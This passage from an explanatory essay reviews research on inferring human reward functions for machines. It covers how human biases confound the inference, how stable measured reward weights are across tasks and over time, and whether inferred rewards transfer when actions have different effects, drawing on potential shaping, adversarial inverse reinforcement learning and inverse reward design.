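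Realistic explanations are probably longer because they have to describe human biases in detail. For example, a realistic planner would have to include the finding that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make simplicity a reliable guide to the true explanation either.

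Psychologists don't suspect the woman on the bus of trying to be malicious and failing, so the argument matters more in practice where both explanations are plausible. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 may mind losses more than they value gains. Or they may want as much money as possible but pay too much attention to the loss, as in Nie and colleagues' second model. An engineer who copies a loss weight of 2 into a reward function assumes the first explanation, which the gambles alone cannot justify.

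### Assuming the errors or learning them

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Observation alone cannot support these judgements, so people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Researchers could try to find the smallest set of such assumptions and build it into their methods.

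Owain Evans and colleagues start with known biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer a person's preferences together with the strength of those biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of human choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. This approach can correct only for the biases its designers thought to include.

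Another possibility is to learn people's errors from tasks in which everyone knows the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that comes close to this. The researchers assume that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Because the reward is fixed, they can infer from the direction of each serve what the player believes about her chances. In principle, they could then apply what they learned about her errors to a task with an unknown goal.

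Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward from data in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that they ran into significant practical difficulties. Even a successful version of this method would need two assumptions. The first is that we know the goal of the training task, but a server who is saving her shoulder for the next match is not simply trying to win this game. The second is that a person's errors carry over to other tasks, but how the server misjudges a serve may be a poor guide to how she misjudges a stranger's needs.

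### How wrong can the assumptions be?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model can be before inferring a reward from it fails. In their analysis, the researcher has unlimited data and assumes one choice rule, while the person may follow another. The inference succeeds if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true reward.

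They prove that a researcher who assumes people follow the softmax rule is guaranteed to infer the correct ranking only if people do follow it, though the researcher can be wrong about people's inverse temperature.

A wrong inverse temperature multiplies every weight by the same number, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example, a wrong value turned a kind agent into an unkind one because the engineer combined the human weight with a reward of 0.8 from somewhere else. Borrowing a complete set of human weights avoids this risk.

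If a researcher only wants to find the best policy, the softmax assumption works as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best one most often. The researcher can still find the best policy if someone is kind 73 percent of the time when the softmax rule predicts 90, but not if a bias makes people choose the worse option most of the time. This lower standard leaves the sizes of the weights uncertain, though, and an engineer needs those sizes to trade kindness against anything new.

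The discount factor is more troublesome. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in it removes the guarantee in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Suppose a person does not care whether she enters a certain room, and her discount factor is 0.9. A researcher who assumes 0.91 could infer a reward of 910 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. These cancel at 0.91, so they fit her indifference perfectly. At her own discount factor, the penalty counts for only 900, so an agent with the inferred reward and her discount factor would value each visit at 10 and keep seeking out the room. Rewards and penalties ten times as large would fit her indifference equally well, but would make each visit worth 100.

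Some such error is likely in practice, because many studies have found that people discount hyperbolically. They are more impatient about short delays than long ones, so no single discount factor describes them.

These are worst cases. Few researchers would take seriously a reward function with a bonus of 910 and a penalty of 1,000 attached to an ordinary room. Most laboratory studies allow only a few features in the reward function, which excludes nearly all such oddities. Rawat and Rust describe such restrictions as the usual way to make a reward identifiable, but warn that a false restriction can produce a model that fits every choice and still gets the reward wrong.

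Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed choices can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For example, a person who is kind 50.5 percent of the time has a weight of about 0.02, and one who is kind 49.5 percent of the time has a weight of about −0.02. Those rewards are opposites if only the sign of the weight matters. But they acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be rare.

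### What brain recordings could add

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why it might help to look inside the person. Alice has a hand that only one rare pair of cards can beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and be relying on his manner, which suggests he has the winning cards. Those two rewards are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the reader would have to know what each variable stood for, and neuroscientists face the same problem with the brain.

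Dopamine is the most promising place to look. In symbols, the equation that Mineault and colleagues would use to work back from the prediction error to the reward is:

r = δ − γV(next) + V(now)

Here δ is the prediction error, γ is the discount factor, and V(now) and V(next) are the old and new values. The values must be in the same unit as δ, and they usually come from a model fitted to the person's choices, so they again depend on assumptions about how people choose. The researcher also needs to know the zero point and unit of the signal that tracks δ, because electrodes record spikes per second and brain scanners record changes in blood oxygen, not units of reward.

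Even a small mistake in estimating value can change the inferred reward. In the earlier example, where an error of 3 implied a reward of 1, overestimating the discounted new value by 1 would have reduced the inferred reward to zero.

A simple experiment might avoid some of these problems. If rewards arrived without warning and led to nothing further, both values would be close to zero and the prediction error would roughly equal the reward. Dividing the response to a stranger's gain by the response to a unit of money would then suggest the weight on kindness, because the unknown unit would cancel out. A response to the stranger's gain half as large as the response to money would suggest a weight of 0.5. The person would not have to make any choices, and the sign of the response could also separate someone who likes helping from someone who helps by mistake. This assumes that the same signal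 carries money and kindness on the same scale, which is doubtful because dopamine signals differ between neurons.

Experiments on rodents have gone further than those on people. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2025)* infers rewards from rodents' behaviour and compares them with recorded dopamine. The two matched better when the model allowed the rewards to have a skewed distribution, as dopamine signals do. The paper builds on work by Markowitz and colleagues (2023), who used recorded dopamine as the reward for a simulated agent and found that the agent reproduced the animals' sequences of behaviour.

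It is hard to conclude from that result that dopamine is the reward, because of a general fact that Rawat and Rust describe. For any function that assigns a number to each situation, adding its discounted value in the next situation to the reward and subtracting its value in the present one does not change behaviour. If the function is the value function, this operation turns the reward into the prediction error. Once learning has settled, an agent trained on prediction errors will therefore behave like an agent trained on rewards, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. So even with a perfect recording of δ, we would still be unable to determine much of what behaviour leaves uncertain, unless we also had the values.

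No published study appears to have recovered a person's reward function from prediction errors in this way. According to Mineault and colleagues, studies that compare inferred rewards with brain activity have generally not used prediction errors. *NeuRL (2022)* likewise infers a subject's reward from behaviour, then learns to predict that reward from the firing of neurons.

Some studies use people's brain signals as rewards for a machine. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback (2021)* cites several in which robots learned from the electrical signal that a person's brain produces when the person notices an error. This signal can teach a robot that it has done something wrong, but it does not provide a reward weight for an engineer to copy.

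Studies of human learning often fix reward values in advance instead of estimating them. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* sets the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a neutral outcome and −1 for a loss, then uses each participant's choices to calculate prediction errors. This is a reasonable way to study learning, but it assumes that a loss counts exactly as much as a win, so it cannot measure a loss weight.

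## Does a person's weight stay the same in another task or role?

Copying a reward weight from a person into a machine makes sense only if the person's weight is stable. If the same person would show a different weight next month, or in a slightly different task, the measured weight reflects the experiment as much as the person. There is little reason to expect a weight that changes between two laboratory tasks to transfer to a machine.

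### Learning parameters in three tasks

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested whether the numbers that describe how people learn stay the same when only the task changes. They asked 291 people aged 8 to 30 to complete three learning tasks in one session, then fitted a reinforcement learning model to each task:

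- In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right flower brought a reward 70 percent of the time and the wrong one 30 percent.
- In the box task, one of two boxes held a gold coin 75 percent of the time and the other was always empty. Every so often, without warning, the boxes swapped roles.
- In the button task, participants learned which of three buttons went with each of several pictures. The right button always brought a reward and the wrong ones never did.

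The learning rate is the fraction of the reward prediction error that a learner adds to its estimate. For positive outcomes, the mean learning rate was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the button task. Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. A high rate makes sense in the box task, because the boxes keep swapping and old evidence soon goes out of date. The model for the button task also included a separate working memory, which may have accounted for much of the fast learning in that task.

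Eckstein and colleagues tested whether people still ranked in the same order across tasks, with the fastest learners in one task also the fastest in the others. They predicted each parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, after allowing for age. Decision noise, the opposite of inverse temperature, partly carried over. Noise in the butterfly task predicted noise in each of the other two tasks, but noise in the box and button tasks, which had the least in common, was not predictive of noise in the other. The learning rate for positive outcomes also carried over only in part, and forgetting did not carry over at all.

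For negative outcomes the relationship was, if anything, reversed. People who learned quickly from an empty box tended to learn slowly from pressing a wrong button. An empty box is weak evidence, since even the right box is empty a quarter of the time, but pressing a wrong button shows for certain that it is wrong. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate".

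Poor model fitting could have produced the same result, so they also simulated learners that had identical parameters in all three tasks and analysed their choices in the same way. The simulated learners' parameters predicted each other across every pair of tasks. Most of the human correlations were well below those of the simulated learners.

These are learning parameters, not reward weights. A learning rate sets how fast someone's estimates change. Engineers also usually choose an artificial agent's learning rate to suit its task, so they have little reason to copy a human one. But the study is indirectly relevant to reward weights, because researchers can estimate only the product of the weight and the inverse temperature from people's choices. Decision noise was more than three times as high in the box task as in the butterfly task, so a researcher who assumed the butterfly task's inverse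 temperature when estimating a weight from the box task would get less than a third of the true weight.

### The same task on another day

Studies of reward weights themselves have mostly tested whether people show the same weight when they repeat a task. They usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. An ICC of 1 means everyone's score stayed the same, and an ICC near 0 means a person's first score is almost no help in predicting their second.

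Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 people on two tasks, twice, two weeks apart. In one task, the researchers adjusted gambles to each person so that the offers were close to the point where that person found it hard to decide. In the other, people chose among four slot machines whose chances of winning and losing kept changing.

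In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) tested 67 volunteers twice, four weeks apart. The volunteers rated and chose between hypothetical everyday rewards and efforts, such as a chocolate cookie or climbing five flights of stairs. Most also squeezed a handgrip to win sums from 1 cent to 20 euros, which they knew were imaginary. The harder they squeezed, the larger the share of each sum they won.

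| Weight | Task | Time between tests | ICC | Group average at the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Gambles | 2 weeks | 0.68 | Lower |
| Sensitivity to wins | Slot machines | 2 weeks | 0.52 | Higher |
| Sensitivity to losses | Slot machines | 2 weeks | 0.45 | No clear change |
| Value of rewards | Ratings and choices | 4 weeks | 0.69 | No clear change |
| Dislike of effort | Ratings and choices | 4 weeks | 0.53 | No clear change |
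| Weight on money | Handgrip | 4 weeks | 0.55 | Higher |
| Weight on effort | Handgrip | 4 weeks | 0.41 | No clear change |

The last two columns measure different things. In the gambles, people who were more loss averse than others tended to stay that way, but the group as a whole became less loss averse. With the everyday efforts, the group average barely moved, from −4.17 to −4.18, although individuals changed rank. An engineer could therefore rely more on the everyday-effort measurement for an average human weight, and more on the gamble measurement for a particular client's weight.

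How much the instability matters depends on the client. Suppose the average loss weight is 2, and a client's answers to a set of gambles imply a weight of 1. Part of that gap is probably chance, so a simple correction multiplies the gap by the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.68, the best guess of the client's weight is 1.32, and an adviser should accept an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 for the client. With a reliability of 0.25, the best guess is 1.75, and the adviser should refuse. Earlier studies of loss aversion that Mkrtchian and colleagues cite found retest correlations from about 0.25 to 0.61, so both cases are realistic.

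Some of the instability is measurement error. When Mkrtchian and colleagues analysed both sessions together in a model that accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate, the correlation for loss aversion rose to 0.87. Longer or better-designed tests could therefore measure a client's weight more precisely, at least over two weeks.

Practice is harder to correct for. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025) describes an experiment in which people repeated a learning task over several days. Their estimated sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first day and three days later, then settled. They may have chosen more consistently once they understood the task, which affects choices in the same way as caring more about the outcomes. It seems unlikely that they came to care almost three times as much. Testing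 them only on the first day would have given a much lower weight.

People's motivation also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with measurement. *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making* (2025) followed people's willingness to work for rewards over 15 days and found that daily changes in motivation drove their choices. *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making* (2025) tested 30 people twice, about a week apart and at the same time of day. Every parameter had an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.4, and estimates from one session predicted a person's choices in the other better than the group's average did.

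The weight people put on novelty may be less stable than their dislike of losses. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) measured directed exploration, the tendency to try options because one knows little about them. After six weeks, its test-retest reliability (ICC) was 0.30 in one task and 0.51 in two others.

### The same weight in another task

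Jaffré and colleagues also compared weights across tasks in the 58 volunteers who completed both. If people have a general weight on reward, those who valued the cookies and other treats highly should also have squeezed harder for money, but the correlation was −0.11. For effort, the expected correlation is negative, because the rating task gives disliked efforts negative values and the handgrip task gives them a positive cost. The correlation was −0.18, which is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

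The sample of 58 people is too small to rule out a weak link, but the results make a strong one unlikely. Jaffré and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Imagining an effort may differ from making one. The rating task also measures how much people value a whole set of items on average, while the handgrip task measures how much more they value each extra euro. If the second explanation is right, the two tasks measure different quantities, and an engineer who wants a robot to have a human "effort weight" must decide which to use. The handgrip task looks like the better guide for a robot that lifts things, but one kind of squeeze is a narrow basis for weighting all physical work.

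The largest body of evidence concerns people's willingness to take risks, which is broader than loss aversion but closely related. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Behavioural measures, such as choices between lotteries, had an estimated reliability of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for questions about people's general willingness to take risks. The average correlation was 0.17 between any two measures and 0.20 between two behavioural measures.

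Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed, so noisy measurement seems to explain little of this low agreement. Whether two measures were of the same type and covered the same area of life mattered far more. People may still have stable attitudes to risk, since the self-report measures were about as stable as some personality traits. But the data suggest that the behavioural tasks researchers usually use to estimate reward weights measure those attitudes poorly. One reason may be that a tightly structured task pushes everyone towards similar behaviour.

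### Learning someone else's aversion to unfairness

People's weights can also change because of what they learn from others. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) used the Ultimatum Game in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers that give them too little but rarely reject offers that give them too much.

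In the first phase of the experiment, 200 participants responded to offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then made decisions on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected only offers that were unfair to the Teacher. For the other half, the Teacher also rejected unfairly generous offers. Finally, participants made decisions for themselves again.

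Participants who had learned from the second Teacher became more likely to reject unfairly generous offers, by about 12 percentage points for 90 cents and 9 points for 70 cents, while the other group did not. Neither group became more likely to reject an even split, so the participants had not just become more inclined to punish in general.

In the usual model of inequity aversion, a person's reward is their own money minus a weight times the gap between the two players. Rejecting 90 cents to avoid an 80-cent gap makes sense only if the weight times 80 is more than 90, so the weight on being ahead must be above 1.125. On this reading, a short lesson raised some participants' weights above that level.

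It isn't certain that their weights changed. Participants may have inferred what the experimenters wanted, or followed the Teacher's example while it was fresh in their minds. The journal, eLife, rated the study's findings important but its evidence incomplete. Zhang and colleagues addressed part of the problem in a second experiment, in which the Teacher gave no feedback on the most extreme offers. Participants still became more likely to reject 10 cents, as they would if they had learned a general dislike of unfairness and not a list of responses. Rejections of 90-cent offers rose by only about 6 percentage points, which fell just short of statistical significance.

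If weights can change this quickly, an engineer has to decide which phase's weight to copy. A weight from the first phase would leave out what the person had learned, and one from the last phase might reflect someone else's recent influence. Either weight would stay fixed in the agent while the person's kept changing. An engineer could instead copy the process that changes the weights, but the agent would then learn how much to value fairness from the people around it, including unfair people.

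### Drivers and passengers

A person may also want different things when they act themselves than when something acts for them. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the common assumption that a self-driving car should copy its owner's driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route while the car drove in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers did not tell them that one style was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out jerky steering.

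Basu and colleagues scored each driving style for defensiveness, using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. In each task, 80 to 93 percent chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 percent failed to identify their actual style. One participant complained about their own lane changes, saying the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

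An engineer who estimated weights on speed and distance from these people's driving would therefore build a car that many of them liked less than a more cautious one. People may weigh safety more heavily as passengers than as drivers, or they may weigh it equally but perceive more danger as passengers because they don't know when the car is about to brake. In the second case the weight would carry over, and the engineer's mistake would be to measure the gap between cars when people care about feeling safe. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

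The study also had only 15 participants, and its main statistical test counts each of them several times, once for each driving task, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The preference for defensive driving was clear in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others participants chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own. The simulator did not move, which may have affected how fast the car seemed to be going.

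More recent work still tends to start from the driver's own behaviour. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, recorded 30 people driving through 20 simulated scenarios, then rewarded a driving model for acting as each driver had. People in user studies could recognise each driver's style in the results, so the copying worked, but Basu and colleagues' participants often preferred something other than an accurate copy. The system also adjusts the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort to suit the traffic and a passenger's instructions, for example when they say they are in a rush. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding that preferences depended on the driving task, although the new weights come from a language model's judgement and not from measurements of passengers.

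Social weights may also depend on the other party's role. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people played five games of trust, cooperation, coordination and fairness, sometimes with a person and sometimes with an AI. In all five, they made choices that led to lower payoffs when their partner was an AI. A fairness weight estimated from games between people may therefore poorly predict how the same people would treat a machine, and an agent that negotiates for them may deal mostly with other machines.

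## Does a human reward hold when actions have different effects?

Even if a person's reward weights never changed, they could fail in a machine whose actions have different effects. Suppose a person faces two buttons and always presses the left one, which delivers food. "Food is worth 1" and "pressing left is worth 1" explain this equally well, no matter how long we watch. If someone then swaps the wires so that the right button delivers the food, an agent with the food reward will press right, while an agent with the button reward will keep pressing left and get no food.

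Nobody would propose the button reward for a person, but the mistake is harder to spot in other cases. A car driver who always starts braking 40 metres before a junction might care about stopping in time, or might simply like braking at that point. Both rewards fit the driver's behaviour, but an agent that drives a loaded lorry with the second reward would also brake at 40 metres, and may roll into the junction.

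### Potential shaping

The ambiguity has a general form, the same one that makes it hard to tell whether dopamine is the reward. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation, and change the reward to

r′ = r + γ·Φ(next) − Φ(now)

This change is called **potential shaping**. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that it never changes which policy is best. Designers use it to speed up training by giving an agent small rewards for progress towards a distant goal. The best policy stays the same because the agent gains the discounted potential of each new situation when it arrives and loses that potential when it leaves, so the added terms cancel. In the long run only the potential of the starting situation remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it.

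Adding a delay to the button example shows this. Pressing left now turns on a green light, and food arrives one step later. Pressing right turns on a red light, and nothing follows. If food is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, pressing left is worth 0.9. If the potential is 1 while the green light is on and 0 otherwise, turning on the green light earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and getting the food earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Pressing left is still worth 0.9, but the reward now comes when the light turns on instead of when the food arrives.

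A researcher who watched the person could therefore write down the reward in at least three ways:

| Reward function | Best action before the swap | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for food | Press left | Press right |
| 1 for food, 0.9 when the green light comes on, −1 when it goes off | Press left | Press right |
| 0.9 for pressing left | Press left | Press left |

The reward for the light still works after the swap because it depends on the light and not on the button. It would still work if food followed the red light instead. Turning on the green light would then add 0.9 to the agent's reward and subtract 1 a step later. These cancel out after discounting, so the agent would go for the food. They cancel in any environment, provided the discount factor stays the same. But an engineer who copied the 0.9 and left out the −1 would build an agent that turns on green lights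 even when no food follows.

The last reward fails because it assumes that actions still have their old effects. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward that depends only on the present situation and the action can include the potential of the next situation only by assuming where the action leads. When the action leads somewhere else, the reward still includes the potential of the situation it used to lead to.

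### Things people cannot do

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes that are safe under all dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a change that is safe only under particular dynamics and matters for machines with unusual powers. It alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same.

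Suppose a vending machine gives out a sandwich or an apple with equal probability. If a sandwich is worth 1 and an apple 0, each purchase is worth 0.5 on average. The same is true if the values are swapped, so a person's purchases can't show which item they prefer. A robot that could see inside the machine and choose an item would need to know that preference.

If a result is impossible for people, its reward can be any number without affecting how well the reward function explains their behaviour. For example, no one can read a million strangers' letters in a second, so a researcher can't learn directly from human choices how bad that would be and has to extrapolate from smaller intrusions. The inferred reward is therefore least reliable where the machine can do more than a person.

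Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, either reward would work for a robot that buys lunch from the same machine without seeing inside.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward **disentangled** from a set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every one of them. If the set includes both ways of wiring the buttons, a reward of 1 for food is disentangled, but a reward of 0.9 for pressing left is not.

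Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single environment is enough for a researcher to recover a reward that still holds when actions have different effects. The true reward must depend only on the situation, not the action, and the researcher must consider only rewards of that kind. Chains of links must also connect every situation to every other, where two situations are linked if some situation can lead to either of them in one step.

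A world that alternates strictly between day and night would break this last condition. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every daytime situation and subtracting 1 from every night-time one would change nothing there, because night always follows day. But an aircraft fast enough to stay in daylight would collect the extra 0.9 repeatedly.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must depend only on the situation. This is true of rewards that depend on situations and actions, but not of rewards that also depend on the next situation, since the reward for the green light also holds under any change of dynamics.

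Their algorithm trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's. One part of the classifier takes only the situation as input and becomes the reward, while another part absorbs the potential shaping. In one test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. A policy that copied the original robot's behaviour scored −59 and did not move the robot forwards at all. A robot trained on the true reward scored 316, more than twice as much as the one trained on the inferred reward.

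Other researchers have since reported poor transfer with this algorithm. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the learning method used inside it, not the approach itself. They got much better transfer by using one learning method to infer the reward and another to train on it in the new environment.

The larger obstacle for human rewards is the assumption that reward depends only on the situation. People dislike effort, which is part of the action, not the situation. They also care whether someone earned money or stole it, even if the bank balance is the same. An engineer could add "this money is stolen" to the description of the situation, but would have to know in advance that it mattered.

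### Watching the same person under two sets of dynamics

The simplest way to settle the button question is to swap the wires and see what the person does. Someone who wants food will switch to the right button, which rules out "pressing left is worth 1". Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is enough. For someone who follows the softmax rule, the reward for an action is

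r = (1/τ)·log π + V(now) − γ·V(next)

where π is how often the person takes the action in that situation, τ is the inverse temperature, and V(next) is an average over the places the action might lead. The researcher can observe π but not V, and every choice of V gives a reward that fits. A second environment gives a second expression for the same reward. Setting the two equal produces one equation for each combination of situation and action.

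With S situations and two environments, the unknowns are the S values in each environment, 2S in total. The reward is identifiable, apart from an added constant, exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2S − 1, which leaves one number free. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 cells, where the agent sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell at random. Raising the chance of a slip from 20 to 40 percent changed the environment enough to identify the reward.

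They also prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the full reward if part of the situation changes by itself, as the weather does. People's choices may show that they carry an umbrella when it rains, but not how much they want the rain to stop. This gap does not matter if the agent cannot change the weather either. In a simulated grid with changing winds, four experts under different wind patterns were enough for the inferred reward to produce the best policy under a new pattern. An agent that could control the wind would need the missing part of the reward.

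Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that Rolland and colleagues' condition is too weak when observations are limited. In their example, a person prefers one of two rooms. In the first environment, the person's actions have no effect on which room they end up in, and in the second, one action slightly changes the odds. The two environments satisfy the condition, but the person acts almost at random in both, so a preference for the other room fits the observations nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the person could choose to stay in the room they like, an agent with the wrong reward would keep leaving it.

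Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two sets of dynamics are by the angle between the sets of shaping terms that can't be detected from behavior under each. If the angle is large, a reward that closely fits an expert under each set of dynamics will work under any dynamics. As the angle θ shrinks, the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/sin²(θ/2), so it is about 66 times larger at 10 degrees than at 90. A reward inferred from a single expert is guaranteed to work only under similar dynamics.

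They tested this on a grid with two simulated experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. One of the new environments shifted the four movement commands by one place, much like swapping the wires. The inferred reward transferred better when the winds were stronger and the experts' environments differed more. But the experiments used between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each expert, while the people in the brain-scanner study of loss aversion made 256 choices each. The guarantees can also require very accurate data.

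### Choosing which environments to use

If demonstrations are hard to collect, researchers can choose the environments that reveal the most about the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first watch the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly choose the environment where another demonstration would add the most information, watch the expert there and update the estimate.

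After the initial phase, the error in the worst of the available environments is guaranteed to shrink roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the error. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier guarantee, halving the error took about four times as many demonstrations. The number of available environments affects the length of the initial phase but not the 1/n rate. If a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available ones reveals, some error will remain however many demonstrations there are.

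In a test with 100 random mazes, an algorithm that actively chose the mazes needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking them in turn reached with 100. The algorithm ran without its initial phase, which the guarantee requires but which slowed learning in practice. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it did not prefer any ordinary cell to another.

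Villin and colleagues also inferred rewards from ten varied environments and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst error for four of the methods, each of which had 100 demonstrations:

| Method | Worst error in new environments (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Inferring the reward, choosing environments actively | 12.6 |
| Inferring the reward, taking environments in turn | 19.6 |
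| Copying the behaviour seen in one environment | 20.0 |
| Inferring the reward from one environment | 24.4 |

The last two rows bear on the argument that a reward generalises better than copied behaviour. Here, a reward inferred from several environments did generalise better, but one inferred from a single environment did worse than copying. Most laboratory studies of human weights use one task with fixed rules.

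### Do the assumptions hold for people and machines?

The experts in all these experiments were simulated agents whose true rewards the researchers knew. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow their idealised model. They extend their results to other kinds of random choice, but leave open whether those describe people any better. People also need time to adapt. Just after the wires are swapped, someone may press left out of habit, and a researcher who stopped recording too soon would conclude that the person likes the left button.

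Villin and colleagues consider an expert whose consistency differs from what the researcher assumes. In the earlier kindness example, a researcher who assumed an inverse temperature of 2 instead of 1 would halve the estimated weight. An agent with the halved weight and an inverse temperature of 2 would be kind 73 percent of the time, as the person was, instead of the 88 percent it would reach with the correct weight. In general, the agent repeats the person's shortfall, and more demonstrations do not remove it. The upper bound on this extra error grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as large when the inferred reward is 20 percent too small as when it is 10 percent too small.

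However, the guarantee covers only small mismatches, and it holds only if a single rescaled reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment. That condition may fail if a person's choices become much noisier when the dynamics change, as they did between Eckstein and colleagues' learning tasks.

The two-environment method also assumes that the true reward is the same in both environments, but people's weights may differ between them. For example, Basu and colleagues' participants preferred a more cautious driving style as passengers than they used as drivers. A researcher who changes the dynamics and sees new behaviour cannot easily tell whether the person's aims have changed or only the means of pursuing them.

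A reward is much easier to identify when we know which features it depends on. In Rolland and colleagues' model of a company deciding how much to invest, the general method could not identify the reward, because market conditions change by themselves. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the weights exactly. A company's accounts list these quantities, but nobody has a complete list of what people care about. Villin and colleagues avoid needing such a list by giving every combination of cell and action its own weight. This is practical in a maze of 49 cells, but a city would have too many combinations.

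The theorems also assume that the human and the machine share the same situations, and in most cases the same actions. The disabled robot still had the same four legs, though two were useless. A delivery robot on wheels has no equivalent of sore feet or a firm handshake, so an engineer would have to decide what should replace them. Rewards that depend on the state of a human body are especially hard to transfer.

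### Treating the estimate as evidence

A more cautious approach is to accept that the estimated reward may be wrong outside the setting it came from. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose this in *Inverse Reward Design* for rewards that designers write by hand. In their example, an engineer tells a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward does not penalise it, and the robot drives straight through any it meets. Under their proposal, the robot would treat her reward as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

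They assume that a designer is more likely to write down a reward if it leads to good results in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β·v)

Here v is how much true reward an agent would earn in the training environment by following the written reward, and β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses the written reward to infer the probability of each possible true reward.

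In the button example, suppose the designer could have written a reward of 1 for food, for pressing left or for pressing right, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the true reward. She writes the reward for pressing left while the left button still delivers food. With β at 3, the food reward and the left-button reward each have a probability of about 48 percent of being the true reward, and the right-button reward has about 4 percent. The robot would therefore remain uncertain whether the true reward was for food or for pressing left, even though the designer wrote the reward for pressing left.

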